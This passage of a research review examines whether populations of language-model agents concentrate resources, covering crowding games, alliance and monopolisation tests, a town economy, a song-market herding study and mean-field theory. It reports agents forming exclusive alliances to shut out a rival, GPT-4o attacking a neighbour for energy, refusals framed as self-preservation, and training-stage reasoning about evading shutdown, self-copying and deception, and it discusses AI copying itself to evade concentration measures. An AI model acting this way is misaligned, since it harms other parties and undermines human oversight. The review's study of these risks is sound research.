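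When four agents competed for two units of capacity, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that request a unit at random with probability C/N, here 1/2, would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents coordinate worse.

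Mori and Johnson's benchmark keeps average demand at capacity, but the payoffs favor a different rate of asking. An agent that asks wins if at most one of the other three asks, and an agent that holds back wins only if all three ask. If every agent asks with probability 0.65, the two choices are equally likely to win, and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to an equilibrium of the game, and only the larger ones went well beyond it. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the best rate for payoff can differ from the best rate for safety. They also caution that the runs differed in more than model size, and they give no confidence intervals for the comparison.

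Some experiments gave every agent the same personality, the closest these tests come to a shared acquisitive bias. With three agents running on the larger models and one unit of capacity, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about the same as if each had asked at random with probability C/N. Overload rates were 70% for agents told to do the opposite of the crowd, 81% for those told to trust recent trends, and 89% for those told to be optimistic. Mori and Johnson attribute overload mainly to similar models reasoning alike and so acting together. The optimists' result doesn't require this, because three agents that each independently ask 80% of the time would overload the system in 90% of rounds.

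Mori and Johnson then sorted all 154 agents from the experiments into three types by behaviour. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds in which an agent asked and there was no overload.

| Type | Share of agents | Requests per 100 rounds | Units received per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59 | 38 |
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85 | 11 |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20 | 2 |

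With every agent weighted equally, the aggressive 27% received about 65% of the units. The agents that asked most often did not gain the most, because they mostly asked when the system was overloaded. Conservative agents' longest stretches without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds.

These figures do not measure concentration within a population, because the agents come from separate games with different capacities. Mori and Johnson call the types tribes, but the agents could not communicate, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into types afterwards. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. When four agents compete for two units, an overload requires at least three of them to ask, so if overloads occur in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must ask during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in one set of four-agent experiments with large models belong to the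 aggressive type, whose average is 21%.

### The same evidence for everyone

Agents can also crowd together when doing so is against each agent's own interest. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A fails and later recovers, after which it can process six jobs per round. Server B can always process two. A status report two rounds out of date still lists A as down.

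In the main test, nine agents have unfinished jobs and one round left. The researchers show all of them a record of a successful request at A. With most models, practically every agent then chooses A, which completes six jobs and leaves B idle. Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight. An agent that joins eight others at A has a 6/9 chance of success, but would be certain to succeed at B.

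The agents see identical prompts and cannot observe each other's choices, so they all choose server A with the same probability. They complete the most jobs, 7.40 on average, when that probability is 0.74. If they knew the capacities and the number of competitors, the symmetric equilibrium would be 0.81, and they would complete 7.29. All five models completed fewer, with GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at about six jobs each. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. The crowding persisted when Ezaki and colleagues told Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing.

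They then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

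Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the agents as a whole saw the same prompts. The overall share of requests to A was also nearly the same (160 and 158 out of 216 for Sol). But Sol agents in a group that shared a number moved in the same direction, which is a small-scale case of common noise, while giving them different numbers spread them across both servers. Haiku always chose A, whatever the number, and Luna's choices hardly changed.

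In a separate test without a failure, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected switched to B, and the eight that B rejected returned to A. The plain mean-field loop overshoots in the same way. Agents that could not see the request counts finished sooner, because most of those rejected by A tried A again.

Crowding does no harm when the crowded server has enough capacity. If only six jobs were left, or if there were a second round to finish them, everyone could choose A without any loss.

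### Over-demand and monopolisation

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests over-demand with a penalty that grows gradually as demand exceeds capacity. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each requests between 2 and 8 units. If the total requested, S, exceeds 20, the server multiplies every request by (20/S)².

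An equal split gives each agent 4 units. If all five instead request 5% more, each receives 3.81, which is 5% less. If only one does so, it receives 4.12 and the others 3.92. The penalty therefore limits a shared bias, but a lone biased agent still gains. An agent that wants only computing power does best to request 8 units, whatever the others do. If all five request 8, each receives 2 and the server delivers half its capacity.

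Huang, Jiang and colleagues varied the order of priorities in the prompt. Agents told to put their own task first caused more throttling than agents told to put the shared limit first or given no order, but throttling occurred under all three prompts. Each run lasted only five rounds.

None of the contests so far lets an agent use its winnings to win more, although some agents can win more often than others. In the El Farol experiments, a unit won in one round gives no advantage in the next. Ezaki and colleagues' agents leave once the server has processed their job, and the shared server divides its power afresh in every round. The experiments also include no outsiders from whom the group could take resources, so they cannot measure the group's share of resources.

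In a second test by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, agents use earnings from earlier work to buy later processor time. Three agents, A, B and C, queue for one processor in that order. Each job has a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent starts with $180, enough for its first stage at the low price, and earns $500 when it completes that stage. It may then move one other agent to the front of the queue before going to the back itself.

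In four of six trials, A used this option after its first stage, always for C. In some logs A gave "Creating an ally" as its reason, and C often did the same for A. When the option was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours, and B never finished. With a fee of $80, the alliance usually ended after A had finished its job, and monopolisation became less frequent.

Under the test's rules, at most two of the three agents can finish their jobs, because two complete jobs fill the cheap hours and no agent can afford a second stage at the high price. If the agents took turns, all three would complete the first stage and none the second. The alliance shut out B but completed two jobs, the maximum possible. In the pattern that Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe for the $80 fee, A finishes and C completes only its first stage, so there is less monopolisation but one fewer completed job.

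The test shows that language-model agents can form an exclusive alliance without being told to. But the $500 pays for only one more stage before the game ends, so the test cannot show whether a lead would keep growing. Testing that would require agents that keep their wealth over many rounds.

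## Language-model agents in a town economy and a song market

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports a simulation in which language-model agents do keep their wealth. It places 100 agents on a map of Lakeside, a tourist area in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy from 762 businesses and can pay one another. Some own a business and can set its prices. Tourists bring money in, a government account takes some out, and a ledger tracks every rupee. The study covers 91 runs. Most lasted two simulated weeks, and most used the model Qwen3.8-27B.

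### Money that stays where it lands

In nine of the runs, 20 randomly selected agents received 5,000 rupees each after the first day. Almost 13 days later, they still held 96.7% of the money, measured against the other 80 agents. Purchase records show nearly the same result. Recipients spent 2,096 rupees on average and the others 1,896. The difference is 4% of the grant and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Regmi and colleagues compare this with people, who typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

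The comparison is loose, because studies of people usually follow spending for months. The agents also had little need for the money. The median agent in an ordinary run ended with about 24,300 rupees, enough to keep spending at the same rate for more than five months. Food is the only purchase the study names among the agents' economic actions. The transfer test is good evidence that these agents hold on to money, but it does not show that they would make an effort to get more.

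The agents also received little of the extra money as wages. When the rate of tourist arrivals was 12 times higher, business revenue was 4.62 times higher, but total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Less than 1% of the additional revenue went to wages. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, whether tourists were few or many.

The rest of the money stayed in business accounts. The study's Gini coefficient covers only the agents' own wallets and bank balances, and it was 0.67 at every rate of tourist arrivals. The distribution might be quite different if business accounts counted as their owners' wealth. Nearly all the additional revenue came from tourists, so the town as a whole gained money while measured concentration among its agents stayed the same. But the experimenters set the number of tourists, so this gain is not evidence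 of the agents' own drive to acquire.

### Hoarding without further concentration

In the longer runs, concentration fell slightly.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Gini coefficient at the end | Share of the richest 10% | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.672 | 58% | 21% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.654 | 54% | 45% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.643 | 51% | 46% |

Within the single 26-week run, the coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643, mostly in the first ten weeks. If wealth had no effect on an agent's later position, about 80% of agents would have moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution.

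Hoarding concentrates wealth when savings earn a return in proportion to their size, as they do for the patient households in Becker's economy. The description of the town mentions no such return. If all agents earn similar wages and save most of them, the Gini coefficient falls, as it does among investors who all gain the same amount from a rising stock. Adding the same amount to every agent's wealth, about 5% of the initial average, would lower the coefficient from 0.674 to 0.643. Equal additions can't be the whole explanation, because they would leave the ranking unchanged, and nearly half the agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution.

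The study has several limits. Prices stay fixed unless an owner decides to change them, and agents did so only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues have not separated the agents' reluctance to change prices from the effect of the default prices. They planned 30 runs for each main condition but completed nine, and the results beyond two weeks rest on five runs in all. They work for Karela Technologies, whose platform they tested. They have released the data and the analysis code but not the platform.

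The results also depend on the model. With gpt-oss-20b in place of Qwen, the Gini coefficient rose by 5.8% and median wealth fell by 23%, although its economic actions also failed more than twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect in six matched pairs of runs. *SimCity* (2025) simulates an economy in which language models act as households, firms, a central bank and a government, and reports reproducing a checklist of established macroeconomic patterns. The town's stagnant wages and prices may therefore come from its design rather than from language models in general.

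### A market in which popularity accumulates

An early lead counts for much more in the song market of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The paper adapts Music Lab, a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Here the songs are new and machine-generated, and the agents only read the lyrics. Each agent has a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. One at a time, the agents see all 48 titles, pick four, read their lyrics and decide which of the four to recommend.

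For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate worlds:

- In one world, 1,440 agents choose without any information about earlier choices.
- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each see how many recommendations every song has received so far, with the titles in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each see the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

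This makes 168,480 agents in total. The table gives the average Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of all recommendations. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

| | No counts | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

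The human participants of 2006 started from a much lower coefficient, 0.187. Counts raised it by 0.153 under weak influence and by 0.311 under strong influence. The language models' average rises were 0.260 and 0.348, but the reasoning models' rises were smaller than the human ones. The models may have started higher because copies of one model favour the same titles even with different personas.

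Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' independent appeal, measured in the world without counts, did for every model. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, whose later choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and only 0.118 with independent appeal. Counts could therefore lead to different songs winning in different worlds, as well as strengthen existing favourites. Among people, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of the experiment in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the language models, it did not move consistently in either direction, although a longer experiment might have shown a consistent movement.

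More capable models were less prone to herding. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's score on a composite benchmark and the distance of its choices from those it made independently was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. These are associations among a small number of models that also differ in size and training. The comparison with people is weaker still. People listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people also saw the songs in a grid, while the models saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark.

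Popularity accumulates to the songs, while each agent acts once and gains nothing from its choice, so the coefficients above measure inequality among songs rather than among agents. They show that concentration does not require the beneficiaries to be acquisitive, since songs have no goals. The feedback comes from agents following one another's choices, as in the softmax model with a positive J. If the songs were competing sellers and every recommendation were a purchase, the same herding would concentrate income among a few sellers, however little they sought to earn. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment involved no sales.

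### Influence among the agents

Attention can also concentrate on agents themselves. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) had groups of 8 to 512 agents with the same model, prompt and tools work together on coding, planning and reasoning tasks. An agent's output at each step is a claim, which other agents can revise, contradict, merge with other claims or break into subtasks. Across 1.5 million such interactions, the busiest 10% of active agents did more than a tenth of the work. In the largest populations, their share reached as much as about 34%, 24 percentage points above an equal share.

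Chance explains part of this. If agents made ten contributions each on average, entirely at random, the busiest tenth would still account for about 16%. The explanation that Venkatesh and Cui offer for the rest is that agents return to claims that have already attracted attention. They model the probability that the next step builds on claim i as

Pᵢ = xᵢ^β / Σⱼ xⱼ^β,

where xᵢ is the amount of earlier activity on the claim and β measures how strongly activity attracts more activity.

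Suppose there are only two claims, with 20 and 10 earlier uses, so the leader has two thirds of the total. At β = 0.5, the leader has a 59% chance of getting the next use, which is less than its current share, so the two claims tend to even out. At β = 1, the chance is two thirds, and the leader's share stays the same on average. At β = 2, the chance is 80%, and the leader's share grows until it gets nearly every new use. The critical value for a fixed set of claims is therefore β = 1. Venkatesh and Cui infer a β above zero that increases with the number of agents, but a positive β is not enough to produce a runaway leader. Limits on context length and task depth also cut off the largest cascades of activity in their data.

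This kind of influence need not follow wealth. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds, with two family clans built into the design. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, but accumulated utility made no reliable difference. The link between proposals and authority is partly mechanical, because authority here means how often others adopt an agent's proposals, so an agent that proposes nothing can have none.

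### Whether language models are acquisitive

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) comes closer to measuring an acquisitive bias directly than the town or the song market does. It uses a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gains 50 when it finds an energy source, and dies when it runs out. It can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt gives the agents these rules but no goal.

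When energy was plentiful, models differed in how much of it they sought. Most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced soon after they reached 150 units, but a minority built up far larger reserves first. In another setting, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. Telling agents, in one added sentence, that they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition.

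In another test, agents had to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only 33.3% of trials when it led through a poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time when the route was poisoned. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding a task. But the prompt warned that an agent in the poison zone would die soon, so agents might have refused because they expected to die before reaching the treasure.

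These results are hard to translate into a value for b, the taste for acquiring in the softmax model. The agents have no task, so there is no baseline for measuring an acquisitive bias. The prompt also mentions killing for energy as an available action, which may encourage it. The study attributes the behaviour to survival reasoning in human-written training text, but the behaviour drops sharply under the game framing, so it also depends heavily on wording.

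Training can move related tendencies in either direction. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 test scenarios to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. After the model was trained on example answers, a judge model found reasoning of the kind that instrumental convergence predicts in 25.0% of its responses. The figure peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The peak figure is especially uncertain because a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of those responses. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, concealment, strategic compliance and deception, but none directly tests whether the model acquires resources.

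This gap is common. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that experiments often measure power-seeking as a tendency to escape human control or to beat people by illegitimate means, such as altering the board in a chess game. A model could do these things without taking more computing power or money than it needs, and it could also hoard those resources while staying under human control and following the rules. The current evidence therefore gives no reliable estimate of b, and the differences between models, prompts and training stages make a single value for all language models unlikely.

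### Collective bias without an obvious individual one

Even a good test of a single agent could miss a bias that appears only in a population. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) demonstrated this with a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each choose a name from a list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds but is not told that it belongs to a population. Most of the models tested agreed on a single name within about 15 rounds per agent.

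When there were only two names to choose from, an agent with no memory showed no statistically detectable preference between them, yet populations settled on one name more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in one model with the names M and Q. Agents repeated their first name 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. They treated the two names alike until the third round. After one particular history of two failures, they chose M with probability 0.848, but after the same history with the names swapped, they chose Q with probability only 0.451.

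If the two histories are equally common, agents in this position choose M about 70% of the time. They then meet M more often in successful rounds, which makes them repeat it, and the whole population converges on M. The individual agents are biased too, but only in how they respond to certain histories, so a test on an agent without memory cannot detect the bias.

These agents try to match a partner's choice of name, so they aren't competing for resources. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, also note that the agents are otherwise identical and have few objectives of their own. They propose studying how resources become concentrated in populations whose members do pursue separate objectives, and suggest allocation caps if well-resourced agents keep monopolising scarce goods. Swapped histories could be used to look for an acquisitive bias in such a population.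 An experimenter could show an agent a record of rounds in which it acquired or abstained, then swap the two actions throughout, along with their payoffs, and check whether its next choice swaps as well.

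## Where the mean-field approximation fails

Chance decided some of the outcomes in the naming game. Mean-field models leave out chance because the effects of individual random events usually cancel out in a large population, but Yardim and colleagues constructed a game in which these effects grow.

### Small gaps that grow

The game has two main states, Left and Right, and four others that only record which side an agent was on and which of two actions, A or B, it took there. Each agent starts on either side with probability 1/2. A round lasts two steps. The agents first choose their actions, and then each of them lands on Left with probability

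ω(x) = 1/2 + 8(x − 1/2),

where x is the fraction of agents that were on Left. (If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the probability is 0 or 1.) The actions have no influence on where anyone lands.

In the mean-field model, exactly half the agents start on Left, and the split stays even forever. In a population of a million, the initial fraction on Left typically differs from one half by about 0.0005, and the rule multiplies this gap by eight every round. The table tracks a population that starts with this gap, ignoring the smaller effect of new random variation in later rounds.

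| Round | On Left in the mean field | On Left among a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 | 50% | 50.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |

A million times as many agents would delay the collapse by only three rounds.

Yardim and colleagues' proof uses a factor of 5 instead of 8 to account for new randomness in each round. After h rounds, the expected distance between the actual distribution and the mean field is at least 0.09 × 5ʰ/√N, until 5ʰ/√N reaches 1. With a million agents, √N is 1,000, so 5ʰ/√N reaches 0.625 after four rounds.

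The error also makes the equilibrium policy perform poorly. Action A gives a higher reward when an agent's own side is crowded, and B gives a higher reward when the other side is. In the mean field the sides are equal, and a small bonus for the rarer action makes an even mix of A and B the only equilibrium. Once everyone is on the same side, A gives almost the full reward and B almost nothing, so in every round an agent that keeps mixing gets about half the reward it could. To prevent this loss, the number of agents would have to grow exponentially with the length of the game.

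No agent in this game is biased, but the rule would amplify a bias in the same way. Suppose each agent starts on Left with probability 0.501. The mean-field model then predicts that everyone is on Left after three rounds. In a finite population, chance variation in the first round can outweigh the bias and lead everyone to Right instead. By a rough calculation, all agents end up on Left in only 58% of cases with 10,000 agents, compared with 98% with a million. The mean-field model correctly predicts that the agents all end up on the same side, but in the smaller population it predicts the wrong side 42% of the time.

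Gaps cannot grow in this way if L ≤ 1, meaning that one step of the game never moves two distributions further apart. This always holds when an agent's transitions don't depend on what the others do, so that crowding affects only rewards. Crowding affects only rewards in the pool game, but in Huang's capital game total investment affects how fast each agent's wealth grows.

The condition also matters in stationary games. Yardim and colleagues prove that when it holds, the error in a game with discount factor γ is at most of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N. They also construct a game that violates the condition and has an error of at least order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.95 this exponent is −0.074, so halving the lower bound takes almost 12,000 times as many agents.

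### Equilibria that are hard to find

An accurate approximation is of little use if computing it takes too long. Yardim and colleagues prove that several mean-field problems are PPAD-complete, which means they are as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game with a few players. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, and computer scientists conjecture that none exists.

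One of these problems is the second step of the mean-field loop on its own, which is to find a distribution that stays constant under a given policy. This is hard for some stationary games, even though no agent optimises anything. Another of the problems is finding an equilibrium of a game with only two periods and transitions that don't depend on the population.

Finding an equilibrium remains hard even if rewards are linear in the mean field, at least when the required accuracy can be arbitrarily high. The proof encodes a two-player game as a game with a large population. Half the agents play as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first period, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's strategies. In the second, it receives the average reward that this strategy would earn against the strategies chosen by the other half. An equilibrium of the population game is therefore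 an equilibrium of the two-player game, so a fast method for finding the former could also be used to solve two-player games quickly.

These are worst-case results, and the difficulty comes from games with many states. A game with a single price or average, like most that economists use to study wealth, can be easy to solve. Monotone games, in which popular actions become less rewarding, are also tractable if transitions don't depend on the population. But a learning process that quickly reached equilibrium in every game would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. So if the conjecture is right, agents in some games would take impractically long to reach equilibrium, and in those games the equilibrium poorly predicts who ends up with the resources.

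### Agents that make the same mistakes

So far, each agent's luck has been independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that every agent's choice has variance σ² and that any two choices have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of N terms σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var = σ² (r + (1 − r)/N).

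The second term vanishes as the population grows, but the first does not. The table shows how many independent agents it would take for their fluctuations to average out equally well.

| Correlation r | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 5,000 | 9,901 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

When the correlation between any two agents' choices is r = 0.01, the average choice of a million agents fluctuates about as much as that of 100 independent agents. This correlation is hard to notice in any one pair, and copies of one AI system could easily exceed it. When Ezaki and colleagues showed nine agents the same evidence, practically all of them chose the same server under most of the models tested.

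Correlation weakens the argument that a small bias is bound to decide the majority in a large population. In the softmax model, an average choice of m = 0.01 makes a majority of acquirers practically certain among a million independent agents. If the agents' choices instead have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.01, the expected surplus of acquirers is only a tenth of its standard deviation, and acquirers form a majority only about 54% of the time. Adding agents doesn't help, because the bias outweighs the shared noise only if m is larger than √r, which is 0.1 here.

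Shared errors can average out over time if they are independent from one period to the next. The expected total surplus then equals its standard deviation after about 100 periods and is twice its standard deviation after 400. If the agents repeat the same shared error in every period, it never averages out and affects resources as a bias would.

### Games with common noise

Theorists handle shared shocks by putting them into the model. In the version that Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, use, the fraction of agents in each state evolves as

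μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s, μₜ) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ, eₜ₊₁),

where eₜ₊₁ is a random shock that hits everyone. The agents' private luck still averages out. Once the current mean field and the shock are known, the next mean field is certain, as *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) points out. Before the shock, nobody can foresee it.

The policy πₜ now depends on μₜ as well as on the agent's own state, because agents have to react to how the shocks have changed the population. This makes the game much harder to solve. With two possible shocks per period, there are 1,024 possible shock histories after ten periods, and an equilibrium policy has to work for all of them.

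In the pool game, common noise can make a small bias hard to recognize. Let λ be 1, and let the unit's value g be 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. Every agent is told the value. Then 20% or 40% of the agents draw, however many there are. A bias of 0.05 raises these figures to 25% and 45%. The effect of the bias is as large as before, but someone who doesn't know g could mistake it for a run of periods with high g.

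Lambrecht and Laurière estimate a game's unknown parameters from the paths of the mean field, without observing the shocks. They solve one larger game in which nature draws the parameters at the start and every agent observes them. Its solution contains the equilibrium policy for each candidate value, so they don't have to solve a new game for each one. They then use simulated paths to estimate how likely each value is to produce the observed data.

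In one test, where agents choose positions near a popular beach bar, the method recovered an unknown reward parameter from 100 paths with only five of 20 time steps visible. In another, it estimated ten parameters, including how much agents dislike crowds, from a single path. Lambrecht and Laurière also applied it to data from the French electricity market, but they do not claim that this simplified model has predictive value.

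No method can distinguish two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations, however much data is available. Lambrecht and Laurière call such values consistent. In the pool game, drawing depends only on the sum g + b, so we cannot tell from records of drawing alone whether there is a bias or a unit is worth more to the task. The method also assumes that the population is in equilibrium.

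Other work from 2026 studies how agents learn under common noise. Carmona and Laurière study a cooperative population in which a planner draws one random policy for everyone and each agent then draws its own action. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I* (2026) develops the theory behind a form of Q-learning for cooperative populations, and *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies learners that imitate others' policies. All these models require the modeller to specify the shock and its probabilities, which is easier for electricity demand than for an unnoticed mistake shared by copies of a language model.

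### An agent large enough to matter

An agent that holds a finite share of all resources, such as the oligarch in the yard-sale model or the miner with cheap electricity, can shift the mean field by itself. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) describes games with one such major player and a large population of minor ones. The usual loop fails in these games because its first step holds the mean field fixed while an agent optimises, yet a change in the major player's behaviour can change the mean field even if all the minor players keep the same policy.

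There are two common ways to define a solution. In a major-minor game, the major player and the minor players are in a Nash equilibrium, so each side's policy is optimal given the other's. In a Stackelberg game, the major player commits to a policy first, and the minor players then reach an equilibrium among themselves.

The difference can be large. As an illustration (not a published result), suppose that the unbiased pool game with g = 0.3 and λ = 1 gains a major player that can draw any number of units and values each one 0.05 more than the minor players do. In the Nash equilibrium, the major player draws 0.05 units per minor player, which is 17% of all units drawn, and the fraction of minor players that draw falls from 30% to 25%. The major player stops there because, with the minor players' policy fixed, drawing another unit would increase the crowding on all the units it already draws.

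If the major player can commit first, it draws 0.30 units per minor player, and the minor players draw nothing. They give up one unit for every unit it takes, so crowding doesn't increase until they have all left. The same small bias now gives the major player the whole supply. But this requires a commitment that the minor players can see and the major player cannot take back, such as a long-term contract.

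*Complex Markets and Mean Field Games* (2026) uses the first kind of solution for a market in which one dominant firm provides liquidity to many small traders and must account for how they will respond to its strategy. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (2026) describes how the minor players face an ordinary mean-field game given the major player's behaviour, while every decision the major player makes affects all of them.

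A major player also creates common noise. *Major-minor mean field games* (2025) explains that random shocks to a major player don't average out, so the population as a whole evolves randomly. For example, if an oligarch that owns half of all resources has a bad year, everyone who trades with it does too.

These games are much harder to solve than standard ones. Laurière knows of an algorithm for finite states and discrete time, based on fictitious play, but of no numerical method for the general problem in continuous time and space. The result also depends on what each side can observe, which it usually doesn't in a standard game. The model is also limited for studying concentration because the major player is there from the start. It can show how a dominant agent behaves but not how one of many equals becomes dominant.

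### Agents that interact with different crowds

In a standard mean-field game, every agent responds to the same distribution, but real agents may compete mostly with those that use the same data centre or trade in the same market. In a graphon game, each agent has a label u between 0 and 1, and a function W(u, v), the graphon, specifies how strongly agents u and v affect each other. Each agent then responds to its own weighted version of the mean field.

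Suppose half the agents in the pool game have a bias of 0.05 and the other half have none, with g = 0.3 and λ = 1. Agents crowd others in their own half with weight 1 and those in the other half with weight w. At w = 0 the halves use separate pools, and at w = 1 they share one.

| Weight w between the halves | Biased agents that draw | Unbiased agents that draw | Biased half's share of all units |
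|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 33% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 11% | 85% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 100% |

When the pools are separate, the biased agents crowd only one another and take slightly more than half of the units. As the pools overlap more, more of the crowding affects the unbiased agents, who give up sooner. Above w = 0.86, the unbiased agents draw nothing.

Graphons suit dense networks, in which each agent interacts with a substantial fraction of the population. Laurière also lists extensions to sparser networks. If an agent has only a few partners, the partners' luck doesn't average out, which can change the result. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, wealth condensed on a sparse network but not when everyone traded with everyone.

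### Fixed numbers and fixed rules

All these extensions still fix the terms of the game before play begins. Laurière's basic finite game consists of an initial distribution, rules for how states change, the strength of the noise, costs during and at the end of play, and the number of players N. In his multi-population games, each group's share of the agents is also fixed.

An AI agent with enough resources could copy itself, which can make measures of concentration misleading. Suppose that 100 agents hold one unit of wealth each and another agent holds 100 units. The Gini coefficient is 0.49. If the rich agent makes 99 copies of itself and divides its wealth equally among all 100, every agent has one unit and the coefficient drops to zero. But this group still holds half of the total wealth. If its members coordinate, they are effectively a major player, and if each agent may draw only one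 unit from a shared pool, together they can draw 100.

Copying can also speed up a slow process. A biased type that starts at 1% of the population and grows 1% a week faster than the rest reaches half the population in less than nine years. Models that add newcomers, such as Bouché and Pakhnin's growing economy, let N change, but their newcomers are not copies that the rich pay for.

Wealth can also change the rules. In the yard-sale model, the redistribution rate τ is constant, and if the richer party's advantage ζ is 10% above τ, the richest agent ends up with 9.1% of all wealth. Suppose instead that wealth buys influence, so that the rate falls to τ(1 − c) when the richest agent holds a share c. That share then grows at the relative rate (ζ − τ)(1 − c), which stays positive until the agent owns everything. The threshold is still ζ = τ, but just above it the richest agent now ends up with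 all the wealth instead of a small share.

A Stackelberg game can represent a leader that sets the rules, and Laurière cites applications to carbon taxes. But the modeller chooses the leader in advance, so these games do not cover an agent that gains control of the rules by becoming rich.
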